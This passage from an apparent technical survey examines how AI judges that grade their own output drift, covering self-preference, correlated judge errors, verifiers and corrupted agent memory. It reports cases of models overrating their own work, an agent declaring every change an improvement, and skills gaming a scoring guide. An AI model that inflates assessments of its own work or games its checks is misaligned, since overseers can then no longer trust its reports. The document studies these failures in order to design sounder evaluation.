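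The table covers the case where reference data keep a fixed share of every round. Accumulation doesn't guarantee this, because the original data become a smaller part of the pool as new output arrives. Qiao and colleagues prove that accumulation then stops working as a safeguard. If a filter always keeps the candidates closest to a fixed target, the variance still falls to zero.

The decline follows a power law, so it is fast at first and slow later. In the bell-curve example, if the filter keeps the half of each round's numbers closest to the center and the samples are large, about 14% of the original variance remains after 10 rounds and 2% after 100. The original data make up 9% of the pool after 10 rounds and 1% after 100. Without the filter, nearly all of the variance would remain.

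### When the judge changes along with the model

All these calculations use a judge with fixed preferences, but if one model both writes and judges, retraining changes the judge too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a similar case in which people's tastes drift toward what a model shows them. The same equations can describe a judge that comes to prefer whatever it has recently trained on.

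Suppose two equally good styles start with shares of 52% and 48%, and the judge initially has no preference between them. Each style's reward is the judge's current preference for it, which starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward the style's current share in each round. With many candidates per choice, the leading style reaches 79% after 10 rounds and 99% after 15. If the other style had started with 52%, it would have won. With a fixed judge, the winner depends on the judge's bias, but here a small early lead created the bias.

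Wei and colleagues prove that this "winner lock-in" occurs whenever one output starts with a large enough advantage and the training data contain only selected output. They also prove that training leads to the same final state from any starting point if reference data make up more than five sixths of the training set. This bound is cautious, since in the two-style example anything above one third is enough to bring the shares back to 50%.

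### Self-refinement and self-rewarding

The most direct evidence on self-judging comes from loops without training. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had six models improve their own work for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its text, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. The main task was translating from four languages, including Yoruba and Armenian, into English. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, down to a minimum of −25. Self-bias was the model's score minus the true score, which usually came from an automatic comparison with a human translation.

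A graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations by hand:

| Model | Self-bias at the start | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations did not measurably improve, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes, writing that they had developed it. After two revisions, the mistake was still there, but GPT-4 had raised its own score for the sentence from −11 to a perfect 0. The human score was still −11.

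These models are long obsolete, and the acceptance rule explains part of the growth. Because the model keeps a revision only when its own score rises, that score can hardly fall. If the translations don't improve, the gap has to widen, even if the judge's errors are random and it favors no author. Xu and colleagues also didn't have other models grade the same revisions, so the growth can't be attributed to self-preference. The results do show that a loop can reward higher scores even when the work doesn't improve.

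Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by replacing the self-feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with a human reference and marks the errors without correcting them. Over five rounds, the bias stayed lower than under self-feedback, and the translations improved by the automatic measure. Because InstructScore had access to the reference, the result supports using reference answers more than using a second model. Larger size also helped, as the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model leveled off after the fifth round while that of the two smaller models kept growing.

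Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues described in 2024, adds the missing step. The model writes several answers to each request, scores them itself, and then trains on the best ones. Xu and colleagues tested the selection step with three models on the Yoruba sentences, measuring how much each model overrated the answers it picked:

| Answers to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA 2 7B |
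|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Choosing from more answers increased the overrating in all three, but random error would have the same effect. For example, if an unbiased judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 32 equally good translations is overrated by about 10 points on average. Xu and colleagues did not train the models on the selected answers, so the test doesn't show what would have happened in the next round.

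### Political slant over three rounds of retraining

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained their models. In their main task, a model continues news articles, and its continuations become the next round's training data. Each round used 5,000 examples. To imitate left-leaning users losing interest in a right-leaning model, the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over three rounds. They then had the model continue a balanced set of 1,000 articles and measured the share of continuations that a classifier labeled right-leaning. An unbiased model should score about 50%.

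| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles, training the previous model further | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Model-written articles, training the previous model further | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Real articles, starting from the base model each time | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Model-written articles, starting from the base model each time | 55.9% | 64.9% |

When the text was real, the changing mix of articles raised the score by only 4 or 5 points. Model-written text added about 12 more points when each round continued from the previous model, but only 4 when each round started from the base model. Restarting from the base model seems to remove much of what would otherwise build up in the weights. Text quality also fell with model-written data, from 2.54 to about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

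Wang and colleagues attribute some of the growth to the simulated users, but a control with Llama 2 7B casts doubt on this. The score rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the share of left-leaning articles fell, and to 74.6% when that share stayed fixed. The score rose to 70.6% with a fixed share and the same prompts every round. New prompts each round therefore seem to have mattered more than the users' reaction.

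Adding text from a second model didn't stop the drift either. When half of the training text came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model being retrained, and half from Llama 3.1 8B, the score still rose from 61.6% to 71.8%. Text from another model doesn't work as reference data if it is biased in the same direction.

None of these loops had a judge, since every continuation went into the training set. A preliminary experiment added a separate program that chose the more coherent answer in each pair, and used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After three rounds, the right-leaning score fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, and text quality rose from 2.28 to 2.50. Selection by a criterion unrelated to politics did not increase the slant here, and may have limited it. Because the model didn't choose its own training data, the experiment doesn't test self-rewarding.

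Bias can shrink even as a model gets worse. In a math task, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds while its overall accuracy fell.

### Models that train on each other's selected output

Much of the text that models train on comes from other models, whose users or judges may have different preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on real data and on selected output from both. More selection by people brings a model closer to their preferences when it is the only model, but can move it further away when there are two.

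One of the paper's examples has two abstract features, which could stand for accuracy and detail. People reward the first model only for accuracy. The outputs they pick would raise its accuracy by one unit but lower its detail by one unit. The second model learns from these outputs, and the first model then learns from the second. Once both have adjusted, each lost unit of detail lowers the first model's accuracy by 1.5 units. More selection therefore reduces its accuracy by half a unit overall (1 − 1.5).

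With the numbers Zhang and colleagues chose, the two models would never reach this state, because each exchange would move them further from it. But if the links between them are weaker, the models can settle and still produce the reversal, so the mechanism is sound.

Their experiment with CIFAR-10 images shows this in practice. It used two image generators, one with a reward for warm colors and the other with a reward for cool colors. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half selected. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected images per round. This increased the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its generated images came from the cool model. With a larger share, the extra images reduced the reward because many of them reflected the opposite preference.

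A benchmark may not reveal such changes. Zhang and colleagues also trained two small language models, one for summarizing long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, entirely on each other's data. Each model's scores barely changed on its own task but improved on the other model's kind of text.

This dilution can reduce self-preference. If two models each give their own style a weight of 1.1, and both train on an equal mix of the examples each model picks, the biases cancel and the styles stay at 50% each. But if the models are related and prefer the same style, the mix is biased in the same way as a single model's picks.

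### Training with an accurate verifier

Selection can also improve a model that trains on its own output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated without a filter, but when an outside verifier removed bad images, they became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

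The gain comes from the verifier's information. In a simpler statistical model, Yi and colleagues represent this information as a region around a center, and the verifier accepts only data consistent with that region. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the estimate toward the center. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the center, even if the center is wrong. A stricter verifier changes only how fast it converges.

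Suppose the true value is 2.0, the verifier's center is 2.2, and the model starts at 1.5. The model improves at first and may pass very close to 2.0, then gets worse as it continues to 2.2. It still ends up better than it started, but a developer who stopped earlier would have had a better model. If the model had started at 2.1, the whole process would have made it worse.

When a model verifies its own work, the center is probably close to where the model already is, so the model has little to gain. It can still improve somewhat if it checks answers better than it writes them, as the BIRD agent did by a small margin. Larger gains require evidence the model doesn't already have, such as a program's test results. Such evidence may also limit self-preference, as with the program-checked corrections that Guey and Bougault tested.

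Even an accurate verifier can do harm if it covers only part of the real data. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that can't share patient records and checks artificial ones against its own. It will keep records that resemble its own patients' and discard realistic ones that resemble those of patients elsewhere. Similarly, if a shop accepts only queries resembling those its analysts have checked, its agent could be trained on flawless queries about orders and gradually lose the ability to answer questions about refunds.

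## Which second opinion can correct a biased store

If the shop's developers stop trusting the grades in the agent's memory, they can get a second opinion on each entry from another model, an automatic check or an analyst. General accuracy isn't enough, because a second model that also accepts counting orders will approve the March query too.

Asadolahi and colleagues turn this into a condition they call the Error-Independence Assumption. Let *V* be the verifier's score for an entry. As before, *U* is the entry's true value (1 or 0) and *b* is the bias of the original grade. The verifier's own error is ν = *V* − *U*. The condition has two parts:

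- The verifier tracks the truth, so *V* and *U* have a high correlation.
- Its errors don't follow the judge's, so ν and *b* have a correlation close to zero.

A coin flip fails the first part, and a second copy of the judge fails the second.

### Why rescaling can't find the wrong entries

The simplest correction uses no verifier. Only 58% of the passing queries on BIRD were right, so the developers could display every passing grade as 0.58 instead of 1. But a wrong query and a right one that both had a grade of 1 would then both have 0.58, and the planner still couldn't distinguish them. Any formula that uses only the grade has this problem, because it gives the same output for equal grades.

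Asadolahi and colleagues tried several such formulas on the small SimpleQA memory, where right answers outscored wrong ones only 41% of the time. Standard rescaling left that figure unchanged. A curve fitted to the correct answers raised it to 59%, the same result as reversing the ranking.

Rescaling can still help, because a planner that sees 0.58 may rely less on its memory in general. A formula can also separate entries if it uses something besides the grade, such as the author. In the earlier example with two agents, 58% of the judge's own passing queries were correct, compared with 68% of the other agent's. If an analyst had checked enough queries to estimate those two rates, displaying them instead of a passing grade would cancel the judge's favoritism on average, but it wouldn't show which queries were wrong.

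### What the variance formula proves

To correct individual entries, the developers need evidence about each one. Suppose they move every grade part of the way toward the verifier's score:

*Q*′ = *Q* − α(*Q* − *V*), with α between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the true value from both sides gives the new bias, *b*′ = (1 − α)*b* + αν. Now split the verifier's error into a part that repeats the judge's bias and a part that doesn't:

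ν = β*b* + η, where β = Cov(ν, *b*) / Var(*b*) and η is uncorrelated with *b*.

The slope β is how much the verifier's error rises, on average, when the judge's bias rises by one. Substituting this and taking the variance gives

Var(*b*′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(*b*) + α² Var(η).

If β is 1 or more, the right side can't be smaller than Var(*b*), so the correction can't reduce the variance. If β is below 1, a small enough step always reduces the variance, because the first term falls in proportion to α while the second grows only with α².

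Asadolahi and colleagues say that this makes their condition necessary for any such correction. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it requires only a slope below 1, not a correlation near zero. For example, if Var(*b*) = 1, β = 0.5 and Var(η) = 0.25, the verifier's errors have a correlation of 0.71 with the judge's bias, about twice the highest value for any verifier in the study. Replacing the grades with the verifier's scores would still halve the variance.

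Variance is also a doubtful target, because it measures the spread of the bias and ignores its average. A judge that inflated every grade by the same amount would have a variance of zero. The variance can even fall while the grades get worse. Suppose the BIRD grader's grades were replaced with the scores of a verifier that passed every query without reading it. The variance would fall from about 0.32 to 0.25, but the average inflation would rise from 0.30 to 0.46, and the grades would no longer contain any information. The requirement to track the truth is needed to exclude this verifier, because the variance formula doesn't exclude it.

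### Larger judges and retrieved evidence

Asadolahi and colleagues then compared real verifiers on the pooled memory of 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. They used each verifier's scores only to lower grades. Before correction, the grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Verifier | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of the corrected grades with the truth |
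|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again to see if its answers agree | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 judges | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Only the check against retrieved evidence made a large difference. Of the 144 passing entries, 15 were right. The check demoted 123 entries but none of those 15, which raised the share of passing entries that were right from 10% to 71%. Demoting 123 entries at random would have demoted about 13 of the 15. When all three GPT-5.4 judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

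These results are good evidence for looking facts up, but weaker evidence against outside judges. All the outside judges came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, so the panel was three related models, and only one other vendor was tested. The questions also have short published answers, so retrieval can come close to finding the answer key. The shop's manager has no published answer to look up for the number of customers in March.

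The error correlations also overstate how far the judges share mistakes, because every judge's errors are zero or negative on right answers and zero or positive on wrong ones. If 5% of the answers are right and two judges pass entries by independent coin flips, their errors still correlate at 0.16. The stronger judges' correlations were about twice that, so some of the overlap is probably real. Measuring the correlation on wrong answers alone would be a better test.

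### Panels of judges

A panel helps more if its members make different mistakes. When *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *c*, the panel carries roughly as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent judges. However many judges join, this number can't exceed 1/*c*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best judge varied by dataset, so a developer without the correct labels couldn't have known which one to use. The labels were majority votes among 100 people, so some of the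 shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Newer judges are more accurate but may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

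Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for much of this. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge is right 96% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Each judge will then appear about 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because judges that answer a mislabeled pair correctly are all marked wrong.

Adding weaker judges to a panel can make its errors less alike, but this doesn't always make up for their lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on RewardBench (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%).

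Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with two "decision models," a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Adding more judges of the same kind helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 judges.

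Outside judges are more useful against self-preference than against shared mistakes. Suppose the shop with two agents hires an unrelated model that passes 90% of right queries and 60% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. It is hardly better at spotting errors than the old judge, which passed 76% of its own wrong queries and 50% of the other agent's. About 36% of the queries that pass are still wrong, but neither agent's queries now have an advantage. An outside judge can remove that advantage without knowing the right answer, as long as it isn't related to either agent.

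### Execution checks on BIRD

Running a query can produce evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion of it. LUCID, the correction method that Asadolahi and colleagues tested on BIRD, flags a stored query in any of these cases:

- The query fails, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, or only empty values, although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or similar text that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old query.

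The program then changes the query's stored grade to a fail. It doesn't delete or rewrite the entry, and it makes no model calls. Asadolahi and colleagues ran the agent through all 1,534 questions twice, in different orders:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

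Self-graded memory helped by only 1.6 points, and correcting it with LUCID raised the benefit to 4.5. LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 points in the first run (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). With only two runs, the usual size of this advantage is uncertain.

It is also unclear why LUCID helped. The BIRD experiment did not test a version that hid the grades from the planner or one that demoted the same number of queries at random. So the gain could come entirely from identifying wrong queries, or partly from making the planner rely less on stored queries in general.

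Demotion has a cost when the flagged query is actually right. Let *g* be the average benefit of demoting a wrong entry, *h* the average harm of demoting a right one, and *P* the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged entries that are wrong. Demotion helps on average if *Pg* is greater than (1 − *P*)*h*, or

*P* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. Asadolahi and colleagues use that value without measuring *g* or *h*. LUCID's checks had a precision of 90%, so they would help overall unless the harm of demoting a right query was more than nine times the benefit of demoting a wrong one. The checks missed many wrong queries, but those kept their existing grades.

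The 90% precision seems to include queries that the judge had already failed, where demotion changes nothing, so precision among passing queries may be lower. High precision also doesn't always mean that a detector is good. In the factual memory, about 90% of the passing entries were wrong, so flagging every passing entry would also have given about 90% precision.

All three checks would miss the error in the shop's March query. A more specific test could catch it by adding a second order for an existing March customer to a copy of the database and running the query again. A count of customers should stay the same, but the March query's result would rise by one. Somebody has to think of this test, however, and a model that confuses orders with customers might expect the count to rise, so the evidence from running code is only as independent as the expected result it is compared with.

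A reference program can mislead in a similar way. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), models used feedback to improve their software tests. Judged against one reference program, the new tests caught 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more faults. When a panel of other accepted programs had to confirm the detections, the gain shrank to about 2 points on one group of problems and disappeared on the other.

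### When the evidence is outside the text

For some goals, the work doesn't contain the evidence a judge would need. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups, which were counted by a simulator the agent couldn't access. The agent proposed six changes in each run. Depending on the run, the choice of which changes to keep was based on the agent's own verdict, the verdict of a stronger model that read the files and the edits, or the signup count.

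The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, though 56% did not increase signups. When the system used the agent's own judgment to decide which changes to keep, it kept all of them. Signups rose from 33 to an average peak of 95, then fell to 77 as harmful changes accumulated.

The stronger judge did better but still made mistakes. The reported rates imply that it accepted nine of 18 changes, including four that reduced signups, and rejected three of the eight that helped. Its runs ended at 87 signups on average, compared with 113 when the count determined acceptance. In extra runs, the count still determined acceptance but the agent saw only the decision, and the average was 110. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from rejecting bad changes, not from giving the agent more information.

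Park and Choi also ran a control task in which success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, so it could check carefully when the files contained the answer. The agent itself still approved changes that achieved nothing.

This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per method. The simulated users responded to only four features of the site, according to a formula the researchers chose, and nobody could have learned its weights from reading the files. A model may know more about real users, so the size of the judge's disadvantage here is weak evidence about other tasks. Selecting changes by signup count produced no false acceptances because the experiment defined success by that count. This method can also favor undesirable changes. The judge rejected one change that removed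 email verification, objecting that it would bring in unverified signups, and the experiment scored this sensible objection as an error.

Judges can do better if they can inspect the results. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as both agent and judge, and gave the judge tools to open files and query the state of the applications. For example, the judge could read a spreadsheet's cells and recompute the totals instead of only checking the headings.

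| Share of tasks completed | 600 office workflows | 97 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Judge with inspection | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

On both sets, inspection closed about a third of the gap to the version guided by true scores, although that version also used a different search method. The gains of 2.7 and 3.5 points are somewhat larger than the typical variation between runs (about 2 points), but each is an average of only three runs. They suggest that new evidence can improve a model's judgment of its own work, even without a second model. The system starts afresh on every task, so the experiment doesn't test whether inspection also keeps errors out of a lasting store.

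### Tests and reference answers for judges

When better evidence is too expensive to collect for every entry, developers can collect it for a few entries and use those to choose or correct a judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose a test for judges that have no reference answer. They assume that such a judge solves the problem itself and checks whether the candidate answer matches. Its ability to separate right from wrong is then

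AUC = ½(1 + *c* − *m*),

where *c* is the probability that the judge's solution matches a right answer and *m* the probability that it matches a wrong one. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge is useful only if *c* is greater than *m*. If its wrong solutions are spread evenly over *k* possible answers, this means solving more than 1/*k* of the problems.

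The BIRD grader's pass rates give it an AUC of only 0.57. Self-judging tends to make *m* large because models often repeat their earlier mistakes.

With Claude Sonnet as the judge, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.49 on research mathematics, where the model solved 27% of the problems and guessing would solve 20%. On factual questions, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.74 when they compared only answers to the same question. When answers to different questions are pooled, a judge can get a high AUC by giving high scores to anything on an easy topic, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

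They then let judges decide which revisions of an agent's skills to keep. On factual questions, a judge that passed the test accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the good ones. A judge that failed it made each kind of mistake 33% of the time. The final skills scored 82.5% with the first judge and 84.2% with the second. Accepting revisions at random gave 87.5%, and using true grades to choose them gave 90.8%. These are averages of three runs, so the order could be due to chance, but passing the test doesn't guarantee better skills.

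*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) takes a similar precaution by checking whether judges can tell known right answers from known wrong ones before using those judges to define a rating scale. To also reveal self-preference, the test set would need equally wrong answers written by the judge and by other authors. It should also resemble the entries the judge will grade, since a judge that is reliable on simple counts may still be lenient toward queries about refunds.

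Reference answers remain useful after deployment. *Who Drifted* (2026) has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items and labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores points to a change in the judge, for instance after its provider updates the model.

Developers can also build a new metric around a few reference answers. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined small automatic detectors, each looking for one kind of defect, and selected combinations that agreed with ten reference items. An agent that used this metric to improve its skills in coding, database queries and report writing gained 88 to 110% as much as it did with true grades or the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards tied to the reference items, the metric stopped detecting anything useful.

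However, with only ten items, a metric that is wrong 26% of the time would still agree with all of them about one time in 20. In the report task, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's skills had come to exploit the scoring guide. A separate judge caught the problem, and a single detector was enough to fix it.

Results from rewriting a judge's instructions are weaker. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used labeled examples to revise the criteria a small model used to judge its own work as an agent. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts it marked as successful fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three cases. Its overall agreement with the true results did not clearly improve.

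*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such attempts in commercial use, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one early test, an automatic optimizer replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. That default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier scores were, so the system adopted the broken prompt. Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule a judge's approval. But reference data can also be wrong, and one incorrect label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules.

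### Tasks without outside evidence

Some tasks have no correct answer that a program or document could supply. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* lists writing a poem, giving health advice and thinking through an ethical question as examples. Health advice fits only partly, because a program can check a recommended dose against a guideline but can't decide how a patient should weigh a longer life against side effects.

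Other tasks have answers that arrive too late. If the shop's agent recommends a marketing plan for next year, the sales figures will eventually provide evidence, but they won't show what a different plan would have achieved. The customer count for March is easier to check, because the answer is already in the sales records and an analyst only needs time to work it out.

The best available evidence of a poem's quality is what readers think of it. An unrelated judge can reveal that the first judge ranks its own poems higher than others do, and replacing the first judge may remove that advantage. But the second judge can't establish which ranking is right, and if both models favor the same clichés, their agreement will hide this shared preference. Only readers can reveal it, and they may disagree among themselves or have picked up the model's taste.

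## Storage and retrieval rules that limit accumulation

When outside evidence about quality doesn't exist or costs too much, a developer can leave the judge as it is and limit the effect of its verdicts. A rule can change which entries the agent retrieves, what the judge sees, or which entries are added to the store or removed from it. None of these rules corrects a wrong verdict, and some do harm when most entries in the store are already wrong.

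### Random slots and reweighting

Exploration adds some randomness to retrieval. Under strict ranking, the shop's planner reads only the top four past queries, so nobody learns whether the fifth works. The developers could instead fill three places by rank and draw the fourth at random from other queries on the same topic, although the random query will often be less useful than the one it replaces.

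The effect of the random place depends on how the system fills it. Suppose a biased judge always ranks the agent's queries above the analysts', so the agent's queries fill all three ranked places, and each month's uses determine the next month's index. If the system fills the random place by drawing from the whole index, the agent's share rises from 50% to 87.5%, then to 96.9%, and continues toward 100%, because each draw reflects the agent's growing share of the index. If the system instead alternates the random place between the agent's queries and the analysts', the agent's share stops at 87.5%.

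Filling retrieval slots at random can also let in bad entries. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues varied how many of an agent's eight retrieved records came from a similarity ranking and drew the rest at random. The memory started with 10% false records.

| Records chosen by ranking | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that false records took over | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

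The ranking couldn't separate true records from false ones, because they differed only by one digit in the answer, which the question didn't contain. Returning the same records repeatedly helped here because nearly all of them were true. In memories that started with 90% false records, false records took over in 93% of runs with random retrieval and in all runs with ranking. Random slots therefore help when the ranking favors bad records but hurt when it favors good ones, so they make most sense for a developer who already distrusts the ranking.

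Even with some exploration, popular items collect more evidence in their favor. Suppose two queries answer the same kind of question, and the system shows query A 80% of the time and query B 20% of the time. A works in half of its uses and B in 70%. After 100 requests, A has about 40 successes and B about 14, so a ranking by number of successes keeps A on top. Inverse propensity weighting divides each item's successes by the probability that the system showed it:

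- A: 40 / 0.8 = 50
- B: 14 / 0.2 = 70

These are estimates of how many successes each query would have had in all 100 requests, and B now comes first. (Here, dividing by the number of uses gives the same answer. The weighting is more useful when the probabilities change with the type of request.)

Reweighting makes estimates noisier for items that the system rarely shows. Each of B's successes counts five times, so B's estimate of 70 has a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 6 for A's. A success for an item that the system shows 1% of the time would count 100 times. An item that it never shows has no estimate, so reweighting needs exploration.

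Reweighting also can't correct wrong verdicts. Suppose the "successes" come from a judge that wrote A and passes 60% of A's failures, but none of B's. A, which works half the time, then appears to work 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. It gets about 64 passes, and 64 / 0.8 = 80, which puts it ahead of B again. This correctly estimates how often the judge would approve A, but not how often A works. Reweighting can stop A's lead from growing just because the system shows it more, but it doesn't remove the judge's original bias.

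### Hiding the author

Another option is to remove authors' names and phrases such as "your own past work" from what the judge sees. This takes almost no effort and prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, but it leaves clues to authorship in the writing itself.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the writing too. Their judges compared two answers to a reading-comprehension question, each with a short justification, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Another model replaced two words of the judge's justification with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but judges picked the right answer more often:

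| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The improvement is small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. That explanation fits Mistral Small poorly, because it improved the most but could identify its own answer only 8% of the time even before the change.

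The edit can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is right. Across cases where the judge's answer was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The method edits only the judge's own text, so the system has to know who wrote each answer.

A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, made the judge recognize its own answer more easily and favor it more. With no difference in style, the judge probably chose the answer it agreed with. Style still mattered, however, since the three stronger judges were more likely to accept the rival's correct choice when it came with a justification they had written themselves. Rewriting both answers in a neutral style may work better, as it reduced the bias in the experiments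 by Chen, Wang and colleagues described earlier.

An ordinary SQL formatter could give all the shop's queries the same spacing, capitalization and table abbreviations without changing what they do. This might stop the judge from preferring the agent's layout. But the March query would still count orders, and a judge that considers this correct would still approve it.

### Consistency checks and source marks

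Under the simplest consistency check, the system saves a new answer only if it agrees with most of the records the agent has just read. The check needs no extra model calls and seems sensible if most of the records are right.

Chen and colleagues found that in all five models, the check helped or made no difference when 10% of the records in the starting memory were false, and hurt or made no difference when 90% were. In a rerun with three of the models, false records made up an average of between 73% and 93% of the final memory without the check, and above 99% with it. Once false records are in the majority, the check admits more of them and rejects the corrections. If the shop's memory already held three queries that counted orders, the check would keep out the first one that counted customers. Many real systems combine agreement with other signals, so they may not fail as badly.

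The developers could instead admit every record but mark where it came from, so that the planner can discount its own earlier guesses. In the same study, such marks had no consistent effect. They cut the rate at which one model copied false records from 80% to 22%, but raised another's from 31% to 58%. The marks helped reliably only when they correlated with truth. A record's origin didn't, because the agent's own answers were about as good as what it had read. Scrambled marks also did harm, leading in all five models to outcomes closer to those with misleading marks than to the midpoint between misleading and truthful ones.

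A tag can help if it carries relevant information. Ma and colleagues studied social stereotypes in agent memory and attached a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it, which reduced the buildup of bias by more than half. A fixed instruction to be fair had a small effect that faded as the conversation went on. For the shop, "checked against the sales records" would be a more useful tag than "written by the agent." The developers should still record the author of each entry because they need it to monitor the memory store, but they should hide the author field from the judge.

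### Adding checked records early

If analysts can check only a few records, it matters when those records enter the memory. Chen and colleagues started with 10 records, nine of them false, and let the agent work for 150 steps. Either 15 or 45 of the records added along the way were true by design. The table shows how often false records took over:

| When the checked records arrived | 15 checked records | 45 checked records |
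|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 3 of 15 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| Evenly spread | 5 of 15 runs | 3 of 15 runs |
| At the end | 6 of 15 runs | 7 of 15 runs |

Without any checked records, false ones took over 7 of 15 runs, so 45 checked records at the end achieved nothing by this measure.

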